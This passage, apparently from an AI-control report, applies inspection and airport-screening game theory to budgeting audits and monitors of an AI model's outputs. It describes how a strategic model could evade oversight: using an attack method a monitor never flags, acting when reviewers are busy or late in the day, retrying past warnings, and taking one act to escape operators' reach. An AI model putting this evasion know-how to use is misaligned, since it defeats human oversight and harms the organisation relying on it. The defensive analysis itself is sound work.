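The experiment is a weak test of the formulas because each method had a single training run, the controller changed several rewards at once, and wrong programs mostly reflect a lack of skill. But the auditor's collapse still matters to an organisation that trains its monitor, because a monitor rewarded only for catches can learn to stay silent when catches are rare or hard to make.

### What changes when operators commit to an audit rate

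In the mixed equilibrium, the organisation loses about as much as it would spend on auditing every output by hand. Auditing 5% of outputs catches, on average, fewer than one of the 13 bad outputs a day. The missed ones cost about $380,000 a day, and the audits cost another $20,000.

Committing to an audit rate avoids most of this cost. If the organisation fixes a rate slightly above 5% and the model knows about it, the model does better by behaving well every time. The organisation then pays about $20,000 a day for audits and loses nothing to bad outputs. Von Stengel (2014) proves a general version of this result in *Recursive Inspection Games*. An inspector who commits uses the same inspection rate as in the mixed equilibrium, but the other side complies and the inspector is better off, while the other side's expected payoff stays the same.

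The promise is hard to keep because once the model behaves, every audit finds nothing, and a manager who looks only at recent results will want to cut the audits. If the model expects the cut, the promise has no effect. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel or similar device so that the other side can verify the probability of an inspection. An organisation could similarly have software randomly select outputs for audit at a fixed rate, and keep the audit budget out of the control of whoever runs the model.

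A fixed rate also makes it harder to respond to new information. Leshem's *Commitment versus Flexibility* studies an enforcer who cannot commit to a plan for every contingency and so must weigh the benefits of commitment against the loss of flexibility. This conflict is fairly mild for AI review, because the operators can commit to a *minimum* rate of random audits and spend the rest of the budget as they see fit.

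### The price of deterrence when checks are imperfect

A reviewer that misses some bad outputs has to check more outputs to create the same risk of detection. If deterring the model takes a 5% chance of catching each bad output, a reviewer with recall *r* has to check 5% ÷ *r* of all outputs. For the day's 10,000 outputs, the strong monitor, with 90% recall, would have to check 556 at a cost of $556. Human auditors, with 95% recall, would have to check 526 at a cost of $21,053, about five times the whole budget.

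The strong monitor's $556 leaves out the cost of false alarms. Suppose the operators penalise the model only when a human auditor confirms the alarm, and use the settings from the earlier calculations:

| Reviewer of randomly chosen outputs | Chance of catching a bad output it checks | Outputs to check | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human auditors alone | 95% | 526 | $21,053 |
| Strong monitor, sending 7.5% to auditors | 85.5% | 585 | $2,339 |
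| Strong monitor, sending 2.5% to auditors | 76% | 658 | $1,316 |

The setting that raises fewer alarms is cheaper, although the monitor misses more of the bad outputs it reads. Random checks can draw on 10,000 outputs, so the strong monitor can make up for those misses by reading another 73, which costs less than paying people to investigate the extra alarms. At this setting, the remaining $4,000 of the budget would cover 2,000 outputs and give a bad output a 15% chance of detection wherever it appears. Spending the same money directly on human audits would give it a chance of less than 1%.

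Operators might save money by penalising the model on the strong monitor's word alone. False alarms then weaken deterrence, because a model that sometimes receives the penalty for good work has less to lose by doing bad work. In Agarwal and colleagues' version with imperfect verdicts, the audit rate that deters is

*g* ÷ [(recall − false-positive rate) × (*r*ₐ − *r*ₘ)].

The strong monitor, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 7.5%, would have to check 606 outputs a day and would penalise about 45 harmless ones. Agarwal and colleagues also correct for a solver that does not always produce what it intends. If a tenth of its attempts at good work turn out bad, and a tenth of its attempts at bad work turn out good, the required audit rate rises by a quarter.

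Once there is enough review to deter cheating, adding more can also do harm because of false alarms. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies firms such as lenders, whose applicants can either improve their finances or fake them. An applicant stops faking when the chance of being caught, multiplied by what they would lose, is at least as large as the gain from faking. Beyond that point, extra checks only lead to more false accusations against honest people, so total welfare is highest at the audit level that just deters faking.

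They also find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers to reach that level with severe penalties and few checks, while a planner acting for the public, who counts that harm, prefers milder penalties and more checks. An organisation may face the same choice if it responds to an alarm by taking the model offline, since users lose the service whether or not the alarm was real.

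### When the budget is too small to deter anyone

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, ask how to audit a population of people who may lie. One of their examples is the US Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays a monthly benefit only to people who claim to have less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency commits to an audit policy, and then everyone decides what to report. A policy may have several possible equilibria, and Das and colleagues judge it by the one that is worst for the agency.

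In the simplest case, half the population qualifies for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Anyone caught falsely claiming the higher payment loses 4. People who qualify for 1 therefore get 2 − 4*p* on average by lying, where *p* is the audit rate for high claims, and 1 by telling the truth. They lie when *p* is below a quarter. At exactly a quarter they are indifferent, so in the worst case they all lie and the agency's payoff is 0.25. Just above a quarter they all tell the truth, and the payoff jumps to almost 1.9. Auditing slightly too little reduces the agency's payoff much more than auditing slightly too much, and operators can only estimate the threshold, so they should set the audit rate somewhat above their estimate.

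A fixed number of audits creates another problem, because the chance of being audited falls as more people lie. Suppose 10,000 people can claim a higher payment, only 5,000 of them qualify for it, and the agency can do 2,000 audits, all on people who claim it. If only those who qualify claim it, the audit rate is 40% and nobody else gains by lying. If all 10,000 claim it, the rate drops to 20% and everyone who doesn't qualify gains by lying. Both situations are equilibria. Das and colleagues prove that in this kind of game, universal lying remains possible under every policy until the budget passes a threshold, which is 2,500 audits in this example. Below that threshold, more audits catch more liars but cannot guarantee that anyone will be deterred.

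Review of flagged AI outputs can have the same weakness. Suppose the cheap monitor described earlier, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, sends its alarms to perfect auditors who can read 100 a day. With one bad output a day, there are about 101 alarms, and the bad output has an 89% chance of detection. With 2,000 bad outputs, there are about 1,880 alarms, and each bad output has a 4.8% chance. If deterrence requires a 5% chance, the policy deters a single bad output but not 2,000 in a day. Copies of one AI model may well make the same choice at the same time, so simultaneous misbehavior is more likely than it would be among unrelated people.

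The total number of alarms would reveal such a flood. In Das and colleagues' solution, the agency's policy depends on how many people make each claim, and when too many claim the highest payment, the agency directs all its audits at those claims. This works only if the budget is above the threshold. An organisation can use less of its budget by committing to pause the model whenever alarms far exceed the usual number.

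Harsher penalties are useful in this setting, unlike in the game without commitment. Das and colleagues show that when the penalty rises, the agency can cut its audit rates in proportion without changing anyone's choices, so a harsher penalty never hurts the agency. With a penalty of 8 in the simple case, the budget threshold falls from 2,500 audits to 1,250, so the 2,000 audits are enough. However, their model assumes that audits never accuse an honest person, and they leave imperfect verification to future work. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that severe penalties do harm when verification is imperfect.

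Full deterrence is not always worth the cost either. In some of Das and colleagues' simulations, the best policy lets the lowest group overstate its claim because preventing those false claims would cost more than tolerating them.

### Should the monitor's threshold depend on the base rate?

Analysts usually set a detector's threshold using decision theory. They estimate how common fraud is, assign a cost to each kind of error and choose the point on the ROC curve with the lowest expected cost. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, object that this method treats the rate of fraud as fixed, when fraudsters respond to the detector. They find that it often makes a detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and that firms usually have lower costs if they work out how fraudsters will respond. Their earlier paper, *Configuration of Intrusion Detection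 Systems* (2003), raised the same objection for software that detects network break-ins.

In the invented example, choosing audits by expected loss can buy more or fewer than deterrence requires. With one bad output in 10,000 and a loss of $30,000 from each, a direct audit by someone with 95% recall is worth $40 if the chance that the output is bad exceeds about 1 in 700. The top 1% of the cheap monitor's ranking meets this threshold and the next band does not, so a decision analyst would buy 100 audits a day and catch 47.5% of bad outputs. If a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter the model, auditing only the top 11 outputs would do so. If deterrence requires a 60% chance, the 100 audits would not deter the model, despite costing $4,000 a day.

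Once the audits deter the model, the records contain no bad outputs. An analyst who updates the base rate from those records will conclude that no audit is worth doing, and misbehaviour will return when the audits stop.

Van Binsbergen and Marx reply that decision theory can handle all this if the analyst builds the decision tree properly. The tree should contain the user's best response to each setting the firm might choose, instead of a fixed probability of fraud. They prove that this gives the same answer as game theory when the firm moves first, the user sees its choice, and there is only one best response.

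Simultaneous choices are harder to analyze, because solving the firm's tree requires the solution to the user's tree, and vice versa. In their wage example, a firm that expects a little too much shirking inspects everyone, so nobody shirks, so the firm stops inspecting. Alternating between the trees may never lead to a stable answer, and they accept that game theory can handle this case in a way that a single decision tree cannot.

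They also correct a step in the original argument. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan placed the firm's best choice inside the region where the user strictly prefers honesty. But for every setting inside that region, there is a slightly cheaper one closer to the edge, so none of them is best. The equilibrium is on the edge, where the user is indifferent but stays honest.

The disagreement matters less than the titles suggest. Both sides reject a fixed fraud rate when users are strategic, and a decision tree that includes the users' response is effectively a game-theoretic model. It also makes sense for operators to move first, since Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, find that a firm's payoff is highest when it does. The more serious difficulty, which Cavusoglu and Raghunathan raise themselves, is that their method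 requires the fraudster's gains and losses, which are much harder to estimate than the fraud rate.

Auditing only the top 11 outputs also works only if the model cannot influence its own suspicion scores. A model that knows which bad outputs score low could produce those without risking an audit. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every flagged answer, and each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. The draw happens only after the answer and the flag are final. Every answer then has at least that fixed chance of being judged, and the auditor has a reason to speak up because the judge might catch what it missed. To deter misbehaviour that the cheap monitor never flags, the random checks alone must provide the full 5%, which costs the $1,316 a day calculated above. That leaves about $2,700 of the $4,000 for the most suspicious outputs.

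### What could deter an AI model?

Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in the sense that training makes a behaviour more likely. They do not assume that an AI model fears a penalty. When an audit finds an output bad and training gives it a lower reward, similar outputs become rarer. The model does not have to know the audit rate, because the average reward for misbehaving falls as the rate rises.

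Audits deter a model in this way only if their results feed back into its training. If the organisation buys access to a finished model and cannot retrain it, audits still catch bad outputs but do not make them less likely. If it trains the model itself, it can freely choose the gap between reward and penalty, and a wider gap needs fewer audits. But a model trained against a fixed monitor can learn to exploit the monitor's weaknesses, so Agarwal and colleagues train the auditor alongside the solver.

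Rare bad behaviour is also hard to train away. If a model produces one bad output a day and each has a 5% chance of detection, training would receive one penalised example every 20 days on average. The formula gives the audit rate at which the average reward favours good behaviour, but not how long a model takes to learn from so few examples. Operators could speed up learning by training on test tasks that tempt the model more often, if what it learns there carries over to real work.

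Making honesty more attractive reduces the amount of review needed. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, faking an asset report lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.2, being caught lowers it by a further 2, and qualifying honestly lowers it by 0.6. Faking stops being the better option once the chance of detection reaches (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2, or 20%. If qualifying honestly lowered the payoff by only 0.4, a 10% chance would be enough. The equivalent for a coding model is to let it keep most of its reward when it reports that it could not finish a task. The reward for such a report has to be small, because when Agarwal and colleagues gave a solver trained alone a positive reward for declining, it ended up declining almost everything.

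An announced audit rate could also deter misbehaviour without any training, if the model can read the policy and acts on the consequences it expects, such as retraining or loss of access. Commitment matters most in this case, because the model must believe the announcement. The operators would need to know what the model wants and how much it would give up for it, which is harder to learn than a fraudster's interest in money. They could raise the announced rate in steps on test tasks and see where behaviour changes, though a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

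Some misbehaviour will not respond to any audit rate. A fixed bias in a finished model continues whatever the audit policy is. A model may also expect a single act to gain it more than any penalty could take away, for instance if the act would put it beyond the operators' reach. In the formula, *g* is then larger than *r*ₐ − *r*ₘ, and the required audit rate is above 100%. Against such a model, a 5% chance of detection stops only one attempt in 20.

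## How should different reviewers be mixed against an attacker who knows the policy?

An attacker chooses how to misbehave as well as whether to, and reviewers differ in what they notice. A strong monitor may be better than any person at spotting a backdoor in a long code change, yet miss a change to a billing rule that looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the business. An attacker that knows the mix of reviewers will pick the method it handles worst. The minimax allocation is the split that gives the best result when the attacker responds this way, and research on airport security shows how to calculate it.

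### Screening airport passengers

In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) describe a "threat screening game" they developed with the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The game categorizes passengers by risk level and flight. The TSA sets the risk level from information such as flight history, so an attacker can choose the flight but not the risk level. X-ray machines, metal detectors and other screening resources work in teams, and each resource can handle only a certain number of people an hour. Each team has a separate detection rate for each attack method, because a metal detector can find a gun but not a non-metallic explosive.

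The screener commits to the odds that a passenger in each category will face each team. The attacker sees these odds, then chooses a flight, a method and a time of day. Suppose that category *i* has *N*ᵢ passengers in a given hour, that the screener sends *n*ᵢⱼ of them on average to team *j*, and that team *j* detects method *m* with probability *E*ⱼₘ. The chance of catching an attacker in category *i* who uses method *m* is then

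*x*ᵢₘ = Σⱼ *E*ⱼₘ*n*ᵢⱼ ÷ *N*ᵢ.

If a catch is worth *D*ᵢ to the screener and a miss is worth *U*ᵢ, which is normally negative, the expected payoff against this attack is *x*ᵢₘ*D*ᵢ + (1 − *x*ᵢₘ)*U*ᵢ. The best policy is the solution to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that ordinary software solves quickly. The unknowns are the numbers *n*ᵢⱼ and a floor *v*, and the aim is to make *v* as high as possible under three conditions:

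- The expected payoff is at least *v* for every category and method that the attacker could choose.
- Every passenger goes to some team, so the *n*ᵢⱼ in each category add up to *N*ᵢ.
- No resource exceeds its capacity across all the teams that use it.

When there are several risk levels, each has its own floor. The screener maximises the average of these floors, weighted by how likely an attacker is to have each risk level. The screener therefore estimates the attacker's likely risk level but assumes the worst about what the attacker will do.

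The linear program's solution may assign an average of 2.8 passengers to a team. Screeners can usually achieve such an average by choosing at random between whole-number plans, but when several teams share a machine, some averages can't be reached this way. Finding the best policy that screeners can carry out is then much harder, and Brown and colleagues do it by adjusting the capacity limits near the linear program's solution. Operators reviewing AI outputs can avoid this problem by giving each output at most one reviewer and fixing the number of each kind of check in advance.

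Brown and colleagues tested the model on randomly generated games with five risk levels, five resources, ten teams and three attack methods. Policies that used both risk level and flight did better than policies that used risk level alone or treated all passengers alike. The coarser policies protected some flights well and left others exposed, and the attacker chose the exposed ones. This was expected because a policy with more information can always ignore it, and so cannot do worse in the model. The payoffs were also random, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real airports. But the reasoning applies to AI review, where operators should vary their checks according to features that the reviewed model cannot change, such as the systems that a task gives it access to.

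Later work made the game practical for large airports. The original method could handle up to 110 flights an hour, but as many as 220 can leave Atlanta in that time. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2018) proves that even a good approximation can be very hard to compute in the worst case. Its approximate method still solved simulated games with up to 280 flights and lost less than 1.5% in solution quality. A review budget with three kinds of reviewer and a few categories of output is small enough for the original linear program.

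### A method that the strong monitor never detects

Operators can use the same program for AI review by replacing the capacities with a budget and adding the option of leaving an output unreviewed. In the invented example, $4,000 a day is left after the cheap monitor has scored all 10,000 outputs. Suppose the attacker can make its bad outputs look as ordinary as any others. The cheap monitor's scores then don't help find them, so all further review has to be random.

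The attacker has two methods, which do equal harm. The strong monitor detects method A 90% of the time and method B never. Human auditors detect A 50% of the time and B 80%. For simplicity, an alarm from the strong monitor counts as a catch without human confirmation. If the operators buy *s* strong checks and *h* human audits, then

chance of catching A = (0.9*s* + 0.5*h*) ÷ 10,000

chance of catching B = 0.8*h* ÷ 10,000

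where *s* + 40*h* = 4,000. Moving money from the strong monitor to people raises the chance of catching B and lowers the chance of catching A. The lower of the two chances is therefore highest where they are equal, which happens when *s* is a third of *h*. The budget then buys about 99 human audits and 33 strong checks.

| Human audits | Strong checks | Chance of catching A | Chance of catching B |
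|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 36% | 0% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 75 | 1,000 | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 99 | 33 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The fourth row is the minimax allocation. It guarantees a 0.8% chance of detection whatever the attacker does, while the first row guarantees nothing, because an attacker that knows the policy will always use B. But compared with the first row, the fourth lowers detection against A by 35 percentage points and raises detection against B by only 0.8 points.

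Neither row would deter an attacker who is deterred only by at least a 5% chance of detection. To reach 5% against B, people would have to audit 625 outputs a day, at a cost of $25,000.

Teams of reviewers don't help here, so random checks should go to different outputs. Giving one output both a strong check and a human audit costs $41 and catches A 95% of the time if the two make independent errors. Spending the same $41 on two outputs gives a 90% chance of catching A in one and a 50% chance in the other.

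### How likely does method B have to be?

Operators who want the highest *expected* detection rate, rather than the best worst case, need to estimate the probability *p* that the attacker will use B. A strong check costs $1 and has a 0.9(1 − *p*) chance of catching a bad output. A human audit costs $40 and has a 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p* chance. The audit catches more per dollar only when *p* is above 97.8%. Below that, all the money should go to strong checks, even though they never detect B.

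If the attacker's best strategy mixes the two methods, it uses B at the same 97.8% rate, because at any other rate the operators could do better by putting all their money into one kind of reviewer. The minimax allocation therefore suits operators who are almost certain to face B.

A strategic attacker will choose B every time if it knows the policy, knows the monitor is blind to B and can carry out B. Operators may be unsure whether the attacker meets these conditions, so it can still be reasonable to assign a fixed probability to B. In Brown and colleagues' model, this uncertainty belongs in the weights on attacker types. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker meets all three conditions and a 50% chance that it can only use A. Spending everything on strong checks catches the attacker 18% of the time on average, compared with 0.8% for the minimax allocation. With these two types,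 the money should go to human audits only if the fully informed attacker is more than about 98% likely.

The worst-case calculation is still useful for finding the weakest part of the system. In this example, improving the strong monitor would help far more than rearranging the budget. Because a human audit costs 40 times as much as a strong check, a strong monitor that caught B 2% of the time would catch B as often per dollar as human auditors do. If it caught B 10% of the time, 4,000 strong checks would give a 4% chance of catching B and a 36% chance of catching A, both higher than under any split in the table.

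So the case for human audits depends on the monitor's detection rate for B being very close to zero. Operators could test this by running the strong monitor on 150 planted examples of B, which would cost $150 plus the cost of making the examples. If the monitor missed every one, its detection rate would be below about 2% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. As with the cases planted to test auditors, the result covers only methods that someone has thought of. Human audits may be worth buying partly because people can notice an attack that nobody put on the list. The linear program leaves out this benefit because it includes only known methods and known detection rates.

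### When some attacks do more harm

With unequal harms, the attacker weighs the damage against the chance of getting caught. If method *m* does harm *H*ₘ and the operators catch it with probability *x*ₘ, the expected loss from an attempt is *H*ₘ(1 − *x*ₘ). The minimax allocation keeps the larger of the two losses as low as possible. Suppose an undetected A costs the organisation $30,000:

| Harm from an undetected B | Human audits | Strong checks | Expected loss from the worse method |
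|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0 | 4,000 | $19,200 |
| $24,000 | 44 | 2,240 | $23,900 |
| $30,000 | 99 | 33 | $29,800 |
| $60,000 | 100 | 0 | $59,500 |

When B does less than 64% as much harm as A, the attacker prefers A even with a 36% chance of being caught, so the operators can safely ignore B. Once B is slightly more harmful than A, all the money goes to human audits. Between those points, a modest change in the estimated harm moves most of the budget, yet few organisations could tell whether one kind of sabotage is 64% or 100% as harmful as another.

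The last column is also a reason not to take the exact split too seriously. When both methods cost $30,000, the minimax allocation lowers the worst expected loss by only about $240 compared with spending everything on strong checks. But if the attacker uses A, the minimax allocation raises the expected loss from $19,200 to $29,800.

Worst-case planning becomes much more useful when the harm is concentrated in a few outputs. Suppose only 1,000 of the day's 10,000 tasks give the model access to payment systems, and an attack there does ten times as much harm. The model cannot change which tasks these are. The operators should spend the whole $4,000 on those 1,000 outputs, because even with that review an attack there has a higher expected payoff than an undetected attack elsewhere. The same 99 audits and 33 strong checks now catch either method 7.9% of the time.

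In practice, a slightly different split is more attractive. Running the strong monitor on all 1,000 sensitive outputs and spending the other $3,000 on 75 human audits gives a 90% chance of catching A and a 6% chance of catching B. This change lowers the chance of catching B by two percentage points but raises the chance of catching A by more than 80. Both chances are above the 5% that earlier examples assumed would deter the model, though deterring an attack worth ten times as much may require a higher chance.

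In *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, McCann and Dahan use smuggling to study harm and reviewer quality together. A smuggler hides items of different values in several locations, each with a limited capacity. An inspector has teams with different detection rates and can send at most one to each location. The smuggler wants to minimise the value of what the inspector finds.

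In one example, five locations can hold 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 items, and the inspector has four teams with detection rates of 90%, 80%, 80% and 55%. In equilibrium, the three best teams rotate among the three largest locations, so an item in any of them has an 83% chance of being found. The fourth team always inspects the fourth location, and nobody inspects the fifth. The smuggler puts one of the two most valuable items in the fifth location, but the inspector still does better to send every team elsewhere, because a team can find more value there than that single item is worth. On average, the inspector finds about 68% of the total value.

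McCann and Dahan also ask which teams to buy. Given the smuggler's equilibrium strategy, each team is worth its detection rate multiplied by the expected value of the goods at its location, and the inspector looks for the most valuable set of teams within the budget. They apply this to drug smuggling through seaports in California and Florida, with a budget of $1 million a year. The cheapest team, made up of police trainees, has 50% accuracy and costs $150,000. The most expensive, which uses German shepherds, has 86.8% accuracy and costs $400,000. The cheaper team gives more accuracy per dollar, but each port can have only one team, so an inspector who buys cheap teams has to spread them across more ports.

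In California, two ports handle 75.8% of the traffic, so an inspector who knows little about the shipments should buy a few accurate teams for the biggest ports. Florida's two largest ports handle only 40.9%, so the same inspector should buy more of the cheaper teams there. With better information, the inspector should instead spread out in California and concentrate on fewer, more accurate teams in Florida. Removing all uncertainty about which of six possible drug mixes the smugglers would send raised the value of seizures by an average of $20.04 million a year in California and $7.38 million in Florida. These figures rest on rough assumptions, including that smugglers can compromise 30% of containers from the regions they control.

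AI review has a similar limit when a few outputs account for most of the possible harm. After the strong monitor has read every sensitive output once, another cheap check of the same kind adds little, and the remaining money is better spent on accuracy. Wide coverage is worth more when harm could come from any of 10,000 outputs.

McCann and Dahan also prove that the inspector in their game gains nothing by hiding the teams' detection rates, because the smuggler's equilibrium strategy does not depend on them. Operators should be careful about applying this result to monitors with blind spots, because each team in the smuggling game is equally good at finding every kind of item. In the example with methods A and B, if all the money goes to strong checks, an attacker that picks a method at random has an 18% chance of getting caught, but one that knows which method the strong monitor misses has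 no chance of getting caught. Operators therefore have a reason to keep their monitors' weaknesses secret even if they publish the audit rate, but they should not count on the secret lasting.

### Which alerts should people read first?

So far, review has been random because the cheap monitor's scores gave no information about the attacker. More often, monitors produce several types of alert that are each of some use, but there are too many alerts for the auditors to read. Yan and colleagues pointed out in their hospital study that if auditors always read the most serious type first, an attacker who knows this can safely choose an attack that triggers only a less serious type the auditors won't reach.

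Suppose there are 100 alerts a day about access to credentials and 100 about unusual code. An undetected attack costs $30,000 if it raises a credential alert and $10,000 if it raises a code alert. Auditors make no mistakes but can read only 100 alerts a day. If they always read the credential alerts first, they never reach the code alerts, and the attacker can do $10,000 of harm without risk of detection. Splitting the audits evenly is worse, because an attack on credentials then costs $15,000 on average. The best split is 75 credential alerts and 25 code alerts, which makes either attack cost $7,500 on average.

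Yan and colleagues turn this idea into a policy for days when the number of alerts varies. The auditor sets a spending limit for each type of alert and then draws the order of the types at random, with chosen probabilities. On a given day, the auditors work through the types in that order. They read alerts of each type until they reach its limit, run out of alerts of that type or exhaust the total budget. If *B* is the total budget, *b*ᵢ the limit for type *i*, *Z*ᵢ the number of alerts of that type and *C*ᵢ the cost of auditing one, the budget left when the auditors reach type *t* is

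*B* − Σ min(*b*ᵢ, *Z*ᵢ*C*ᵢ),

with the sum running over the types that came earlier in the order. The limits stop a busy day for one type from using up the whole budget. The random order means that a would-be snooper cannot know which type the auditors will reach last.

In a small test case, four types of alert average 6, 5, 4 and 4 alerts a day, and the auditors can read ten. The best policy limits each type to three audits and picks one of four orders for auditing the types at random. Since the first three types in the order can use nine of the ten audits, the last may get only one. The first type, which is the most common and offers an attacker the smallest gain, never comes last. The second comes last 20% of the time, the third 41% and the fourth 39%. On a day with average numbers of alerts, each alert has between a 50% and a 55% chance of being audited, with slightly higher chances for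 the types that attackers would gain most from.

Finding the best limits and odds is computationally hard even when the order is fixed, so Yan and colleagues look for a good solution by starting with high limits and gradually lowering them. With moderately small steps, this method came within about 1% of the best result while checking 2.5% of the possible limits.

They then tested the approach on 28 workdays of the hospital's records. The test included only seven types of alert, such as an employee opening the record of someone with the same surname or address. These averaged about 420 alerts a day in total. The policy did better than random orders, random limits and a fixed order that put the most damaging type first. The fixed order did very badly because attackers could predict it. At 90 audits a day, just over a fifth of the alerts, the auditor's loss fell to zero, which Yan and colleagues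 interpret as deterring every potential snooper.

That number of audits is not a guide for other organisations, because Yan and colleagues chose the gains and penalties themselves and assumed that every employee in the sample might attack. They also assumed that attackers are perfectly rational, that each attack happens at once and that attacks are too rare to affect the number of alerts. The last assumption would fail if many copies of an AI model misbehaved on the same day. It is safer to conclude that a fixed order is weak, because that depends on the attacker knowing the order and not on the particular payoffs.

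### Alerts that accumulate

In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) consider a better-informed attacker. It knows the defender's policy, which alerts are waiting and which ones the defender has already investigated. The only thing it doesn't know is which alerts the defender will choose next. It can launch several attacks at once, each of which may raise several types of alert. The defender's policy divides each period's budget according to the alerts currently in the queue, rather than using fixed limits. The researchers found this policy by training neural networks for the attacker and defender in turn, each against the other's best strategies so far.

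The test used Suricata, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions and gives each type of alert a fixed priority. In the simulation, normal traffic produced about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, and in the main comparison the defender could investigate 1,000 alerts. The trained policy cut losses by about half compared with dividing the budget equally among alert types. Equal division did much better than following Suricata's priorities.

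The priorities failed in the simulation because the two types of alert with top priority together produced about 48,000 false alerts per period. A defender with 1,000 investigations would never reach any other alerts, and four of the seven kinds of attack raised no top-priority alerts.

Even among top-priority alerts, some were far more useful than others. A botnet attack raised 4 alerts of one type, which also had 44,100 false alerts, and 54 of another type, which had only 4,000. Investigating 100 random alerts of the first type would have less than a 1% chance of finding the attack, compared with about 74% for the second. Operators can look for the same pattern in their own records. If an attack tends to trigger several types of alert, the best one to investigate is often one that is rarely false, even if it sounds less serious. In the extreme case, where normal traffic never raises a type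 of alert, Tong and colleagues always investigate it.

The policy was also fairly robust. When the defender misjudged how many attacks the attacker could mount, losses rose by about 5%, and overestimating the attacker was slightly better than underestimating it. It also did better than the alternatives against attackers who spread their effort evenly or chose the most damaging attacks. One weakness of the test is that the background traffic came from ten office computers, and the researchers multiplied the number of false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network.

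### Warning before the audit

Audits can be more effective if some users receive a warning first. In 2018, the Vanderbilt hospital began warning staff who tried to open the records of celebrities and other public figures, and asking them to justify their access. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) works out when such a system should warn and how often it should audit after a warning.

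In one of their cases, an employee opens the record of someone with the same surname. The hospital loses 400 points from a missed violation and gains 100 from a caught one. A snooper gains 400 points if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if someone does, so the snooper gives up when the chance of an audit is at least 400 ÷ 2,400, or one in six.

Suppose the hospital can audit only 10% of these alerts. Without warnings, the snooper goes ahead, and the hospital loses 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 100 = 350 points on average. Now suppose the system shows a warning for 60% of alerts and the hospital picks all its audits from those. A warned user has a one-in-six chance of being audited, which is just enough to make the snooper stop. The other 40% receive no warning and no audit, so the snooper succeeds every time. The hospital's average loss is now 0.4 × 400 = 160 points, less than half of what it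 was without warnings, for the same number of audits.

Yan, Xu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best warning policy never leaves the auditor worse off than the best policy without warnings. If warnings would do too much harm, the best policy includes none. On 15 days of hospital data, warnings improved the auditor's expected result by 3% to 77%. The improvement was larger when the hospital had the budget for more audits and smaller when it lost more from each honest employee who gave up after a warning.

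In the hospital's records, 18.6% of users gave up when they saw a warning. With about 197 surname alerts a day, warnings on 60% of them would turn away about 22 honest employees. If the hospital loses one point for each, it loses 22 points a day, well below the 190 points that the warnings save against the snooper. In the model, though, a snooper is present every day. If one turned up once in 100 days, the average saving would be 1.9 points a day, and the warnings would do more harm than good.

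Operators could build a similar warning into an AI agent's tools, so that the agent sometimes learns before acting that the action may be audited. This can help only if the model would rather stop than risk detection. Such a model might also stop legitimate work, so operators would have to measure how often that happens.

Retries are a more serious problem. The example's policy never audits actions that show no warning, so an attacker could back out whenever a warning appears and try again until none does. Yan, Xu and colleagues reply that a hospital employee who backs out has already revealed their identity, and they set aside 1% to 5% of the audit budget for repeated attempts. An AI agent can retry far more easily and may be running in many copies. Operators would need to record every abandoned action, link attempts from different copies and keep the higher audit rate for anything that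 resembles an earlier attempt.

### Attackers who choose their moment

An attacker can also wait until the reviewers are busy. Early versions of the threat screening game set a separate policy for each hour and assumed that passengers arrived at a convenient pace during that hour. In reality, they arrive in bursts before flights, and a busy checkpoint may send a high-risk passenger to a faster but less effective team.

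In *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019) choose the odds for each passenger on arrival, taking the current queues into account. They limit the expected harm from any attack method and make waiting times as short as possible within that limit. A neural network proposes the odds. If its proposal would exceed the limit, the system blends it with odds known to be safe, just enough to meet the limit. In simulations with the same level of risk, waits under the older hourly policies were about 25% longer on average and up to twice as long. The advantage was smaller with many flights, because the bursts of passengers overlapped and arrivals became more even.

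Operators could use the same approach when outputs arrive in bursts. They could let the length of the queue influence which reviewer an output gets, as long as the chance of catching each attack method never falls below a fixed floor. The attacker then gains nothing by waiting for a busy period. If the budget is too small to maintain the floor during the busiest hour, some outputs will have to wait for review.

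The end of the day gives an attacker a similar opportunity. A system that spreads its budget over the number of alerts it expects will have little left by late evening, when few normally arrive, so an attacker who acts then may escape review. Yan, Xu and colleagues stop lowering the estimate of remaining alerts once it falls below a threshold, so the system uses its budget more slowly and keeps some for late alerts. If catching an attack after the fact is still useful, operators can avoid the problem by waiting until the day is over and then drawing the random audits from all of that day's outputs.

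## Does the split change when harm is spread over many small acts?

An attacker that needs many acts to do its damage gives reviewers many chances to catch it. If each act has an independent chance *p* of detection, *k* acts all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one catch is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

In the earlier example with two attack methods, the minimax allocation gave a 0.8% chance of catching an attack by either method. At that rate, an attacker has to act about 88 times before the chance of catching it at least once reaches 50%. Spending the whole budget on the strong monitor gave a 36% chance of catching method A, which rises to 59% over two acts. Reviewers don't get these repeated chances when an attacker needs only one catastrophic act.

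### How repetition favours a mixture

In that example, the strong monitor is good at finding method A but never finds method B, which only human auditors can catch. The table compares an attack that takes one act with an attack that takes 88:

| Human audits | Strong checks | A, one act | B, one act | A, 88 acts | B, 88 acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 36% | 0% | over 99% | 0% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 18% | 0.4% | over 99% | 30% |
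| 75 | 1,000 | 9.4% | 0.6% | over 99% | 41% |
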